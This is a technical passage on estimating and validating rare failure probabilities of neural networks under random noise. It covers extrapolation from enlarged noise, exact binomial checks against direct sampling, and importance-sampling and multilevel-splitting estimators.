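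The adversarially trained network's failure rate is instead close to proportional to the square of the noise level. Exact proportionality would give a 16-fold rise from the weakest setting to the strongest. The half-space law would produce this pattern if the density of images grew in proportion to their distance x from the boundary, g(x) = hx with h a constant, so that few images were close to it. The average failure rate would then be hs²/4. Such a density is plausible because adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images, but averages alone can't confirm it, since curved boundaries could produce a similar rise.

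The noise settings in PRBench are perturbation radii, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that definitions in this literature assign zero probability to noise beyond the radius. This cut-off matters little for common failures but could remove rare ones entirely. Anyone extrapolating from such data would need to know whether the cut-off grows with the noise.

The failure rate also depends on the choice of distribution. At the setting of 0.12, the ordinary network failed on 53% of draws under uniform noise, 69% under Gaussian noise and 70% under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the true distribution is rarely known and can vary with the image, for example when a camera produces more noise in dark areas. They propose searching a set of possible distributions for the one that makes the network fail most often. Extrapolation can't address this uncertainty,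 because P(1) is defined for one chosen distribution.

Individual images contribute very unevenly to these averages. In the uniform-noise results at 0.03 mentioned earlier, the 90% of images that rarely fail can contribute at most 0.90 of the 2.36 percentage points, so the remaining 10% must account for at least 62% of the average. Ford and colleagues also found a wide spread. For a network trained and tested with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images had a failure rate of at least one in a thousand. The other 60% failed less often, and direct sampling takes a lot of computation for these images.

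### The failure regions of single images

Extrapolating image by image requires evidence about the shape of individual failure regions. In an early and fairly broad test, Ford and colleagues compared failure rates with the distance to the nearest failure. They tested ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and ImageNet networks with and without noise training. To find the nearest failures, they used projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error.

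For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 caused failures in about 1.7% of draws. A half-space with that failure rate would lie at a distance of 0.106 from the image, and the attack found a failure at 0.12. Such agreement was typical, but the attack searched only within a distance of 1, so it could not record larger distances. It can also miss the nearest failure and record a distance larger than the true distance to the boundary.

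A second test estimated the distance from noisy images to the nearest failure. Among all failure regions with a given probability, a half-space has the largest median distance, σr, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and r is the reliability index. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for a failure near each copy. For all five networks, the median distances were close to σr, which suggests that the failure regions resembled half-spaces at that noise level. However, the search can only overstate these distances, so the true values may be further below σr.

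Such averages can hide exceptions, such as one ImageNet photograph of a panda. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 made the network answer "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. If the poodle region were a half-space with that probability, it would be 0.246 away from the photograph, and an attack aimed at that class found a failure at 0.189. But an attack allowed to reach any wrong class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A half-space that close would contain 38% of draws. Either the indri region was much thinner than a half-space, or noise made the network answer "indri" far more often than "miniature poodle". An analyst should therefore count every wrong answer as a failure and not assume that the class found by one attack accounts for most failures under noise.

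The clearest exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network. Its training had made it robust to small perturbations, but it labelled only 78.2% of the digits correctly under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to thresholding, where the network in effect turns each grey value into black or white before using it.

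Thresholding can make failure rates change abruptly with the noise level. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and every pixel in the clean digit is black (0) or white (1). With σ = 0.1, a pixel crosses the threshold with probability Φ(−5), so an average of 0.0002 pixels change in a 784-pixel image. With σ = 0.3, the average is 37. If a failure requires j particular pixels to change at once, the failure region is the corner of j conditions described earlier, and asymptotic sampling underestimates the failure probability.

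Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) later examined one failure region in much more detail in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*. They trained a network on MNIST with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, which labelled about 95% of test digits correctly. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2 to one correctly labelled digit and searched for what they call dominating points.

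The first dominating point is the nearest failure. The search then excludes the half-space that begins at this point and faces away from the clean image, finds the nearest failure outside it, and repeats. A network of this type has a boundary made of flat pieces, so an exact optimisation method can find each point. Bai and colleagues stopped the search after a week, when it had found 100 points. They note that the full number could be much larger.

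This many dominating points do not necessarily rule out a simple curve for P(s), because they need not belong to separate failure regions. A single boundary that bends gradually around the image can produce many of them. Bai and colleagues also estimated the failure probability by importance sampling around between 1 and 41 of the points, and the number used made no noticeable difference. Their estimates agreed with direct sampling of 10⁷ draws at the noise levels where failures were common enough to count.

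Sampling around the nearest failure therefore captured nearly all the failures that the other 40 points could have added. This is encouraging for extrapolation, because the noise doubled over the range studied and distant failures did not visibly become the main source of failures. But the test covered only one digit and a network with 40 hidden neurons, and direct sampling couldn't check the rarest cases. Bai and colleagues report the failure probability for a single image at several noise levels, with separate estimates at the levels where failures are too rare to count. A test of extrapolation would need the same kind of data, but they did not fit a curve to theirs.

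## Checking an extrapolated estimate against direct sampling

An analyst who has failure rates at several noise levels can test an extrapolation without running the network again by predicting the rate at the lowest level from the rates at the others. Sampling at nominal noise is a more direct test but usually needs far more runs. Repeating that comparison over many inputs takes the most runs, but it shows how often the method is wrong and by how much.

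### Hiding the lowest noise level

Asymptotic sampling has two coefficients, so the analyst needs at least three noise levels to be able to hide one. Scaled-sigma sampling has three coefficients and needs four levels. The analyst fits the curve to the higher levels, extends it to the hidden one and compares the two reliability indices:

z = (r̂_measured − r̂_predicted) / √(e²_measured + e²_predicted),

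where each e is a standard error. If the curve has the right shape, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. This requires independent noise at each level. If the analyst draws one set of noise vectors and rescales it for every level, the errors are correlated and the formula no longer holds.

The test works well on the earlier network with one half-space of failures at distance 5 and 1,000 more at distance 7, where asymptotic sampling's estimate of P(1) was about 1,700 times too low. A curve fitted at s = 1.75 and s = 2 predicts a failure rate of 0.105% at s = 1.5, but the true rate is 0.196%. With 100,000 samples at each level, z is typically about −6.7, so the analyst would almost certainly reject the curve.

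A small error at the hidden level can still mean a large error at nominal noise. In the earlier example of a mid-grey image with clipped noise, a curve fitted at s = 3 and s = 4 predicts a rate at s = 2 that is only 13% too high. The same curve gives a P(1) five times too high. Detecting the 13% error reliably takes about 400,000 samples per level. (Here and below, reliable detection means a 95% chance of noticing the error and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the prediction is right.)

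If the curve passes the check, the analyst can refit it with the hidden noise level included, which shortens the extrapolation and makes the final estimate more precise. The analyst can then no longer use that level to check the fit.

Hiding a level fails when the failures that matter at nominal noise are almost absent at every measured level. The corridor described earlier is such a case. Asymptotic sampling at s = 2 and s = 3 finds only the half-space at distance 6, and the fitted curve then gives these predictions:

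| Noise scale s | Predicted failure rate | True failure rate | Share of failures from the corridor | Samples for reliable detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1.25 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 8% | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 1.1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 78% | 8 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.25 × 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 3 × 10⁷ |

The last column treats the prediction as exact. At s = 1.5, where an analyst could easily measure the failure rate, the corridor changes it by only a thousandth. The problem is detectable only at noise levels close to nominal. Detecting it takes the fewest samples at nominal noise, even though failures are rarer there than at any other level in the table, because the prediction there is wrong by a factor of 94 and a few failures are enough to detect such a large error.

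The opposite is true of the clipped image, where detecting the fivefold error at nominal noise would take about 6.4 million samples, many more than detecting the 13% error at s = 2. Hidden levels are therefore efficient for finding errors that grow smoothly along the curve, but finding failures that become common only at low noise requires nominal samples.

### Sampling at nominal noise

Before drawing any nominal samples, the analyst should write down the predicted P(1), the number of samples N and the failure count that would contradict the prediction. N should be fixed in advance because a flexible stopping point biases the result. Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁶ and the analyst stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of draws. On average, the reported rate is nearly 14 times the true rate, because an early failure gives a very high estimate. An analyst who can stop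 at any time can also keep sampling until the count happens to agree with the prediction.

With N fixed, the number of failures k follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact interval for the failure probability. The lower limit L is the probability at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit U is the probability at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time:

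Σᵢ₌ₖᴺ C(N, i) Lⁱ(1 − L)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) Uⁱ(1 − U)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.025.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. If k is zero, the lower limit is zero. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson interval, and it contains the true probability at least 95% of the time, whatever that probability is. For rare failures, both limits are close to a fixed number divided by N:

| Failures k | Lower limit × N | Upper limit × N |
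|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 | 122 |

(The rule of three gives 3/N rather than 3.7/N for zero failures because it puts the whole 5% on one side.)

A Bayesian calculation gives similar intervals. *A Random Field Model and its Application in Industrial Production* (2013) models the failure probability, given k failures in M samples, with a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and M − k + 1. After one failure, the middle 95% runs from 0.24/M to 5.6/M. The upper limit matches the exact interval's, but the lower limit is about ten times higher. Both calculations assume independent draws, but the study applies the beta formula to points from a Sobol sequence, which are not independent, so its interval is only approximate.

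### The corridor at nominal noise

Suppose the analyst draws 5 × 10⁷ nominal samples for the network with the corridor. The expected number of failures would be 0.05 if the fit were right, but it is actually 4.6. The check would therefore usually produce several failures, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−4.6), or about 1%. Five failures, for example, would give an interval for the failure probability from 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, far above the predicted 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

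At the reference speed from the digit experiment, drawing these samples takes about nine hours. Measuring the predicted rate itself with a 10% standard error would take about 2,000 times as long.

A single failure would be harder to interpret. If the fit is right, the chance of one or more failures is 4.8%, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would narrowly reject the fit. The Bayesian interval after one failure also excludes the predicted rate, but the exact two-sided interval includes it. An analyst who had not chosen a rule in advance could use the failure to support either conclusion.

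### Choosing the number of samples

The right N depends on how large an error the analyst needs to detect. Suppose an error matters if the true rate is F times the predicted rate P₀ or more. The analyst looks for an alarm threshold, a number of failures that would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate were P₀ but at least 95% of the time if it were F × P₀. The table shows the smallest samples that satisfy both conditions:

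| Truth ÷ prediction | Alarm threshold | Expected failures if the prediction is right | Expected failures if it is too low by this factor | N for P₀ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 or more | 15.7 | 31.4 | 15.7 million |
| 3 | 10 or more | 5.2 | 15.7 | 5.2 million |
| 10 | 3 or more | 0.63 | 6.3 | 630,000 |
| 100 | 1 or more | 0.03 | 3.0 | 30,000 |

For any other prediction, N changes in inverse proportion to P₀. With P₀ = 10⁻⁹, detecting a tenfold underestimate takes 630 million samples.

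Overestimates take more samples to detect than underestimates, which are usually the more dangerous errors. If the true rate is a tenth of the prediction, the analyst needs enough samples to expect 6.3 failures at the predicted rate. For a prediction of 10⁻⁶, that is 6.3 million samples, compared with 630,000 to detect a tenfold underestimate. In both cases, the sample has to be large enough to produce several failures at the higher of the two rates.

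These calculations treat the prediction as a single number, but an extrapolated estimate has its own interval. If the important claim is an upper limit, the analyst can test the top of the interval instead. For the half-space at d = 5, three noise levels with 10,000 samples each gave a typical upper limit of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. By the rule of three, about 625,000 nominal runs without a failure would support the same limit without any assumption about the curve. That is about twenty times as many runs as the extrapolation used, but they may be justified if a safety decision depends on the limit.

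Formulas that control the absolute error are a poor guide to sample size for rare failures. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents software that tests whether a network's output stays within a permitted set under random inputs. The software has two methods for choosing the sample size in advance. The first estimates the whole distribution of a score that measures how far the output is from the edge of the set, and it needs 3,800,452 samples for a maximum error of 0.001 with 99.9% confidence. The second only tests whether the failure probability is below 0.001, and at the same confidence it needs 12,510 samples with no failures.

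The first sample size grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Keeping the error within 10⁻⁷, or 10% of a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, would require 3.8 × 10¹⁴ samples. The second grows only in inverse proportion to the limit on the failure probability, so a limit of 10⁻⁶ would require about 12.5 million runs without a failure. The exact binomial calculation gives a smaller number, about 6.9 million, because the formula Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues use also covers more general optimisation problems.

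### When the check finds no failures

A nominal check with no failures can rule out specific alternatives. In the corridor example, this outcome has a 95% probability if the fit is right and a 1% probability if the network has the corridor, so it would be strong evidence against the corridor.

Finding no failures in 5 × 10⁷ runs would be only weak evidence for the predicted rate of about 10⁻⁹, because the 95% upper limit would be 6 × 10⁻⁸, about 60 times the prediction. If a narrower corridor of failures raised the true rate, P(1), to 2 × 10⁻⁸, the prediction would be twenty times too low, but 37% of such checks would still find no failures. The analyst would need about 300 million runs without a failure to show, at the same confidence level, that the prediction is at most ten times too low.

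A set of runs without a failure can show that a prediction is too high, but only if the prediction implies several failures in that many runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the average of N samples is almost always zero when the probability is far below 1/N, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The two estimates for the descending airliner are an extreme example.

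A sampling run that finds no failures also doesn't show that a network has none. Webb and colleagues tested a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that other researchers had specified for it. Formal verification, which proves whether a violation exists, had shown that the network could violate 172 of them. Direct sampling with 10¹⁰ draws per property found no violations for 8 of those 172. Each of these 8 results supports an upper limit of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability of a violation. That limit is accurate, but it would be wrong to report that the network never violates these properties.

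Even when direct sampling produces failures, agreement with the extrapolated estimate is limited evidence that the estimate is accurate. If the predicted rate is 10⁻⁶ and five million samples produce the expected five failures, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. The prediction could still be about three times too high or about half the true value.

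### Repeating the test over many inputs

One successful check may be luck, and it covers only one input. For a broader test, the analyst chooses many images whose nominal failure rates are high enough to measure, extrapolates each rate from larger noise without using any nominal data, and compares the results with direct sampling. If 100 images each fail about once in 10,000 draws, collecting about a hundred failures per image takes 10⁸ nominal runs in total, or 18 hours at the reference speed. If they fail once in 100,000 draws, the same precision takes over a week.

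The choice of images can bias the comparison. Suppose the analyst draws 100,000 nominal samples for each image and keeps the images that failed at least once. An image with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has one expected failure, so the analyst keeps it about 63% of the time. Among the kept images with that rate, the average measured rate is 58% too high because the analyst dropped the images without a failure, so a perfect extrapolation would appear to underestimate the rate. The analyst can avoid this by drawing a fresh sample for the comparison after choosing the images.

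The errors are easiest to interpret on a logarithmic scale, as log₁₀(estimate / measured rate). An error of −1 means the estimate is ten times too low, whether the measured rate is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. Absolute errors can be tiny even when the estimates are very poor. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small sets of prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer in much larger, separate sets. In one group of tests, the average absolute error was below 0.02, but the average absolute log error was 1.7, or a factor of about 50.

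Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their predictions were within a factor of ten of the measured value and that 34% were too low. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude were calculated from the same predictions, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The share of underestimates matters because underestimates give developers a false sense of security, as Jones and colleagues note.

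Wu and Hilton used a different measure that penalises underestimates more heavily. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

It is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low.

Wu and Hilton's experiment is a useful example of how to test extrapolation because its reference rates extend much lower than most. They estimated how often small language models choose a particular token, meaning a word or part of a word, after a random prompt. For each combination of three models and eight types of prompt, they drew 2³² samples, about 4.3 billion, and selected 256 tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The methods under test could run the model only 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four types of prompt and made no further changes before testing them on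 the other four.

Even 4.3 billion samples give only about four failures at a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the directly sampled rate has a relative standard error of nearly 50%. This error lowers measured coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contain the sampled rate. If the sampled rate is as imprecise as the extrapolated estimate, only about 83% of correctly calculated intervals will contain it. If its standard error on the log scale is a third of the estimate's, the share rises to about 94%. Measured coverage also depends on the number of images, and has a standard error of about two percentage points with 100 images.

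Intervals can have good coverage even when the estimates are biased, because wide intervals can hide the bias, as they did in the circuit example. Averaging the signed log errors over many images can reveal it. For the half-space at d = 5, a 20% underestimate shifts ln P̂(1) by 0.22, which is too small to detect on one image, where the standard error was 1.56. Averaging over 400 similar images reduces the standard error to 0.078, which is small enough to detect the underestimate.

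### From measurable inputs to safer ones

Direct sampling can test the method precisely only on images with measurable failure rates, but the method is intended for images that fail less often. Good results on the first group may not carry over to the second, partly because the extrapolation is longer for safer images. The failure rate at s = 2 is about 300 times the nominal rate for a half-space with a nominal rate of 10⁻⁴, and 1.4 million times the nominal rate for a half-space at d = 6. A reliability index that is 2% too low overstates the failure probability by 34% in the first case and by more than 100% in the second.

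A more serious problem is that common failures can hide rare ones. Suppose the same corridor around every image adds about 9 × 10⁻⁸ to each failure probability. On an image whose main failure region has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the corridor adds less than 0.1%, so extrapolation looks accurate. On the image with the half-space at distance 6, the same corridor makes the estimate 94 times too low. Testing more images with failure rates near 10⁻⁴ would not reveal the corridor.

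Some evidence suggests that other estimation methods also do worse when failures are rarer. *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) compared methods on engineering problems and found that nearly all of them had larger errors when failure probabilities were very low. It divided the problems at a reliability index of 3.5, or a probability of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. It measured error on the index scale, so the larger errors don't just reflect small errors in the index becoming large errors in the probability. Webb and colleagues found that some settings of their own method became more biased as violations grew rarer, but they could measure this only for probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, where direct sampling was accurate.

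The analyst can look for such a trend by sorting the test images by measured failure rate. If the typical log error grows from 0.1 at rates near 10⁻³ to 0.5 near 10⁻⁵, the method will probably do worse still at 10⁻⁷. A constant error is more encouraging, but it cannot rule out a corridor that matters only at rates below the tested range. Jones and colleagues faced a similar limit, testing predictions for sets of prompts at most a thousand times larger than the ones they fitted, because measuring the true values for larger sets would have taken too much computation.

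### Using the same samples twice

A check is informative only if its samples could have contradicted the estimate. With three noise levels, the scaled-sigma curve passes exactly through all three measured rates whatever the failure region looks like, so this agreement is not evidence that the curve is correct. Including a nominal sample in the fit and then checking against it also weakens the check, though less, because the fit has already moved the curve towards that sample.

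Data used to choose between methods also can't give a fair measure of the chosen method's accuracy. Suppose an analyst tries ten extrapolation methods on one image and reports only the one closest to the measured rate. If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.56 in ln P̂(1), a typical method is wrong by a factor of 2.9, but the best of the ten is typically within 14%. The chosen method would be no more accurate than the others on the next image. Real methods share measurements, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller, but the chosen method still needs to be tested on new images. Wang and colleagues compared many versions of their estimator on 50 images of digits, then tested the best five on 100 other images.

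An estimate that matches its reference unusually closely may share data with it. In the language-model part of their study, Wang and colleagues report an average error of 2.6% against reference probabilities whose intervals extend 27.9% on either side. They rightly describe this as agreement within the uncertainty of the reference. But if these are 95% intervals and the estimate and reference are independent, sampling error in the reference alone would typically separate the estimate from the reference by about 11%. Wang and colleagues correct their estimate using labelled examples, and if the reference comes from the same examples, the sampling errors would largely cancel in the comparison.

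Wu and Hilton also corrected their estimates using known probabilities, partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. For each token, they fitted the correction to all the other tokens, then tested it on the one left out. This protects against overfitting within the tested range. Applying such a correction to much safer inputs is a second extrapolation, which needs its own justification.

### What to report

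A reader needs the following information to judge an extrapolated failure probability:

- the input or set of inputs, the definition of failure, the noise distribution, the value of σ₀, and every processing step between the noise and the network, including clipping;
- the number of samples and failures at every noise level, including discarded levels and the reason for discarding them;
- the formula, the fitted coefficients, and which choices the analyst made after seeing the results;
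- the estimate and its interval, with a statement that the interval covers only sampling error;
- the predicted and measured rates at each hidden noise level, with the standard error of the difference;
- for the nominal check, the prediction, the sample size and alarm threshold fixed in advance, the number of failures, the exact binomial interval, and the smallest error that the check could reliably detect;
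- for tests over many inputs, how the analyst chose them, the range of their measured rates, the average signed and absolute log errors, the share of estimates within a factor of ten, the share that were too low, the interval coverage, and the precision of the reference rates;
- which samples the analyst used to fit the curve, to choose between methods and to check the result;
- how far the reported probability lies below the lowest failure rate at which direct sampling has confirmed the method.

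## Rare-event samplers as a second check

When the predicted failure rate is 10⁻⁹, even a modest check at the nominal noise level takes hundreds of millions of runs. Rare-event samplers can need far fewer, because they steer the noise towards failures and then correct the estimate for the steering. They estimate P(1) without assuming a curve, so their results can show that a fitted curve is wrong. However, they have to find every important failure region, and if a sampler misses one, its estimated error is usually still small.

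### Reweighting enlarged noise

The simplest sampler reuses the enlarged-noise measurements. The analyst gives each failure found at scale s a weight, which is its probability density under nominal noise divided by its density under the enlarged noise:

w(x) = s^M exp(−(|x|²/2)(1 − 1/s²)).

Here M is the number of inputs and |x| is the length of the perturbation in units of σ₀. The total weight of the failures divided by the number of draws is an unbiased importance-sampling estimate of P(1).

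It works well with one input and very badly with hundreds. For a half-space at d = 5 and noise at s = 2, a 10% standard error takes these sample sizes:

| Inputs M | Reweighting from s = 2 | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,000 | 350 million |
| 10 | 1.4 million | 350 million |
| 20 | 88 million | 350 million |
| 784 | about 10¹⁴⁵ | 350 million |

With 784 inputs, a noise vector at s = 2 is about 56 units long, twice the nominal length, and its weight is typically about 10⁻²⁷⁵. The estimate is unbiased only because extremely rare short vectors have weights as high as 10²³⁶, and no realistic sample contains one. An analyst with a million samples would almost certainly report a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Even at s = 1.05, where the noise is close to nominal, the method needs about nine times as many samples as direct sampling.

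### Importance sampling around the nearest failures

Shifting the noise can avoid the poor scaling with the number of inputs that led Webb and colleagues to reject importance sampling for neural networks. Their objection does hold when the noise is widened in every direction. Suppose instead that the noise keeps its standard deviation of σ₀ but is centred on the nearest failure, at distance d. Each sample's weight is then exp(d²/2 − dz), where z is the component of the perturbation in the direction of that failure. The other coordinates cancel, so the weight does not depend on M. For the half-space at d = 5, about half the draws fail, and 570 samples give a 10% standard error however many pixels the image has.

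Shifting towards a single point works only if the failures lie beyond a roughly flat boundary at that point. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, extended the idea to networks with many failure regions. Their procedure runs the search for dominating points described earlier, excluding one half-space after another until no failures are left. The sampler then picks one of the r points at random for each draw and centres the noise there. The weight of a failure x is

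w(x) = r exp(−|x|²/2) / Σᵢ exp(−|x − aᵢ|²/2),

where a₁ to aᵣ are the dominating points. Every failure lies in one of the excluded half-spaces, so no weight can exceed r exp(−d²/2), with d the distance to the nearest point. This limit keeps the sampling error under control.

If the search misses a region, the limit no longer holds. Suppose the failure regions are two half-spaces on opposite sides of the image, both at distance 5, and the sampler is centred on only one. A draw lands in the other with probability 8 × 10⁻²⁴ and would have a weight of at least 2 × 10¹⁶. These draws make the estimator unbiased in theory, but they are too rare to observe, so in practice the estimate is half the true probability. The error is larger if the search finds only the less likely region. If it finds a half-space at distance 5.5 and misses one at distance 5 on the other side, the estimate is sixteen times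 too low, yet about 630 samples still give a reported standard error of 10%.

Bai and colleagues reduced this risk with an exact search. If a network's layers are piecewise linear, each search can be written as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They tested the sampler on a network with two hidden layers that classified telescope images from ten summary features. For one correctly classified input, the search found 217 dominating points. They then used 50,000 samples to estimate the failure probability at each of several noise variances from 0.03 to 0.1.

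They judged accuracy by how narrow the sampler's confidence intervals were and did not compare the estimates with direct sampling. The intervals could be narrow even if the search had missed a region, so the main evidence for these estimates is that the search was exhaustive. Exhaustive searches quickly become impractical for larger problems, and the same group's later search on an MNIST digit was still unfinished after a week. For a large network, an analyst would have to replace the exact search with gradient attacks, which can miss regions.

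### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides one rare event into several common ones, using the failure score g(x), which is zero or more when the network fails. It does not require a search for the nearest failure. The analyst follows these steps in the version that Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2018:

1. Draw N samples of nominal noise and compute their scores.
2. Set a level L₁ that the highest-scoring tenth of the samples reach.
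3. Discard the other samples and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy with a Markov chain, which proposes small random steps and accepts or rejects them so that the samples keep following the nominal distribution restricted to scores of at least L₁.
5. Set the next level from the new scores, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each level:

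P(1) = P(g ≥ L₁) × P(g ≥ L₂ | g ≥ L₁) × … × P(g ≥ 0 | g ≥ L_K₋₁).

For the half-space at d = 5, the product has six factors of 0.1 and a final factor of about 0.29. If the chains mixed perfectly, 10,000 samples per level would give a relative standard error of about 7.5%. With 1,000 chain steps per sample, the calculation takes about 60 million network runs, a tenth of what direct sampling needs for the same error. The advantage grows quickly for rarer failures. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² takes about 110 million runs, while direct sampling needs 10¹⁴ for a 10% error.

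Webb and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling more thoroughly than most later studies. On the car-collision network, splitting found violations of all 172 violable properties, including the 8 that direct sampling had missed. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for direct sampling. For the more common violations, the two methods gave closely matching estimates.

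They then tested larger networks under uniform noise:

| Data set and network | Direct samples per estimate | Time for direct sampling | Time for splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 × 10⁹ | about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100, about 2 million parameters | 5 × 10⁶ | about 1 hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough to count directly. For MNIST, 250 chain steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input dimensions, needed more steps. The number of steps mattered most for the rarest failures.

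Splitting can also detect changes in networks that almost never fail. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network during training that protected it against perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. For perturbations of up to 0.3, the median failure probability over 50 images began to rise again after about 20 rounds of training. Some estimates reached the cut-off of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is too small to check directly.

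### Chains that move too slowly

The product formula assumes that the moved samples represent everything above the current level. If the chains are short, the samples stay near the few survivors they were copied from. Most runs then underestimate the failure probability, while some greatly overestimate it. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) tries to solve this by using the network's gradient to guide the moves.

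A hard level gives a chain no slope to follow, so Tit and colleagues replaced levels with a gradual penalty. Let V(x) be zero for a failure and otherwise the amount by which the score falls short of zero. Each stage gives a sample relative weight exp(−βV(x)). At β = 0 the samples follow nominal noise, and as β grows without limit they concentrate on the failures. Raising β from βₖ to βₖ₊₁ multiplies the running estimate by the average of

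exp(−(βₖ₊₁ − βₖ)V(x)).

The algorithm removes samples at random, is more likely to remove those furthest from failure, and replaces them with copies of the others. It then moves every sample by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the sample as a ball rolling on a surface and uses the gradient as the force. A simpler variant takes a single gradient step per proposal.

On a linear model with a known failure probability, using the gradient made little difference when that probability was 10⁻⁶ and the budget was large, but clearly helped when it was 10⁻¹². On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units, Tit and colleagues estimated a failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ under uniform noise of ±0.15. Splitting with short chains gave far lower values and approached this estimate only with 500 or more steps per level, while the gradient method needed about ten.

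The comparison favours the gradient method in two ways. For most of the long-chain splitting runs, Tit and colleagues used only 8 or 16 samples, whereas Webb and colleagues used 10,000. They also averaged the logarithms of the estimates, which makes a noisy method look biased even if it is unbiased. If an unbiased estimator has normally distributed errors on the log scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, its average logarithm is about 1.15 orders of magnitude too low.

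The reference value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ came from a long run of the gradient method, so the test could not reveal a region that the method always misses. Direct sampling was feasible as a check at a stronger noise setting of ±0.18, where the reference value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, the 5 × 10⁹ samples that Webb and colleagues drew in twenty minutes for a network of similar size would have produced about 850 failures.

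Tit and colleagues also tested two networks trained on ImageNet, using one image for each. For ResNet18, which has about 11 million parameters, the gradient method gave a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, while splitting gave zero even with many samples and long chains. An estimate of zero from a sampler is therefore much weaker evidence that failures are rare than a direct sample without failures, which gives a valid upper limit on the failure probability.

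### Lowering the noise in stages

Splitting raises the required score while the noise stays at its nominal level. Sequential directional importance sampling, which Cheng and colleagues proposed, instead keeps the definition of failure fixed and lowers the noise in stages. It starts from the same data as an extrapolation but draws new samples at each stage instead of fitting a curve.

The analyst first draws enlarged noise, for example at s = 3, until 100 draws have failed. Each failure gives a direction a from the clean input. A line search, which tries several distances along that direction, finds the distance R(a) at which the network starts to fail. If it then fails at every greater distance, the chance that noise of scale s in this direction causes a failure is

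hₛ(a) = 1 − F(R(a)²/s²),

where F is the chi-square distribution function with M degrees of freedom. To lower the noise from s₁ to s₂, the analyst averages the ratio of these chances over the failing directions:

P(s₂) = P(s₁) × average of hₛ₂(a)/hₛ₁(a).

Markov chains then generate directions suited to the new noise level, and the procedure repeats until s = 1.

Both this method and plain reweighting use enlarged-noise samples to estimate a rate at lower noise. Unlike in plain reweighting, the weights in this method are ratios between 0 and 1, because lower noise can only reduce the chance of reaching the boundary, so no single sample can dominate the average. If a stage lowers the failure rate tenfold, 100 independent directions give a relative standard error of at most 30%. For the half-space at d = 5, getting from s = 3 to nominal noise takes five such stages and a smaller one, and the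 combined relative standard error is at most about 70%.

The calculation of hₛ(a) assumes that failures do not end at a greater distance or begin again after a gap. This assumption caused the sevenfold underestimate described earlier.

Rashki and colleagues' asymptotic subset simulation combines sampling with extrapolation. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes nine stages if each stage lowers the probability tenfold. Their method samples only a few of these stages and extrapolates the rest. This takes fewer network runs, but the extrapolated part again depends on an assumed curve, so the method is a weaker check on another extrapolation than a sampler that continues to nominal noise.

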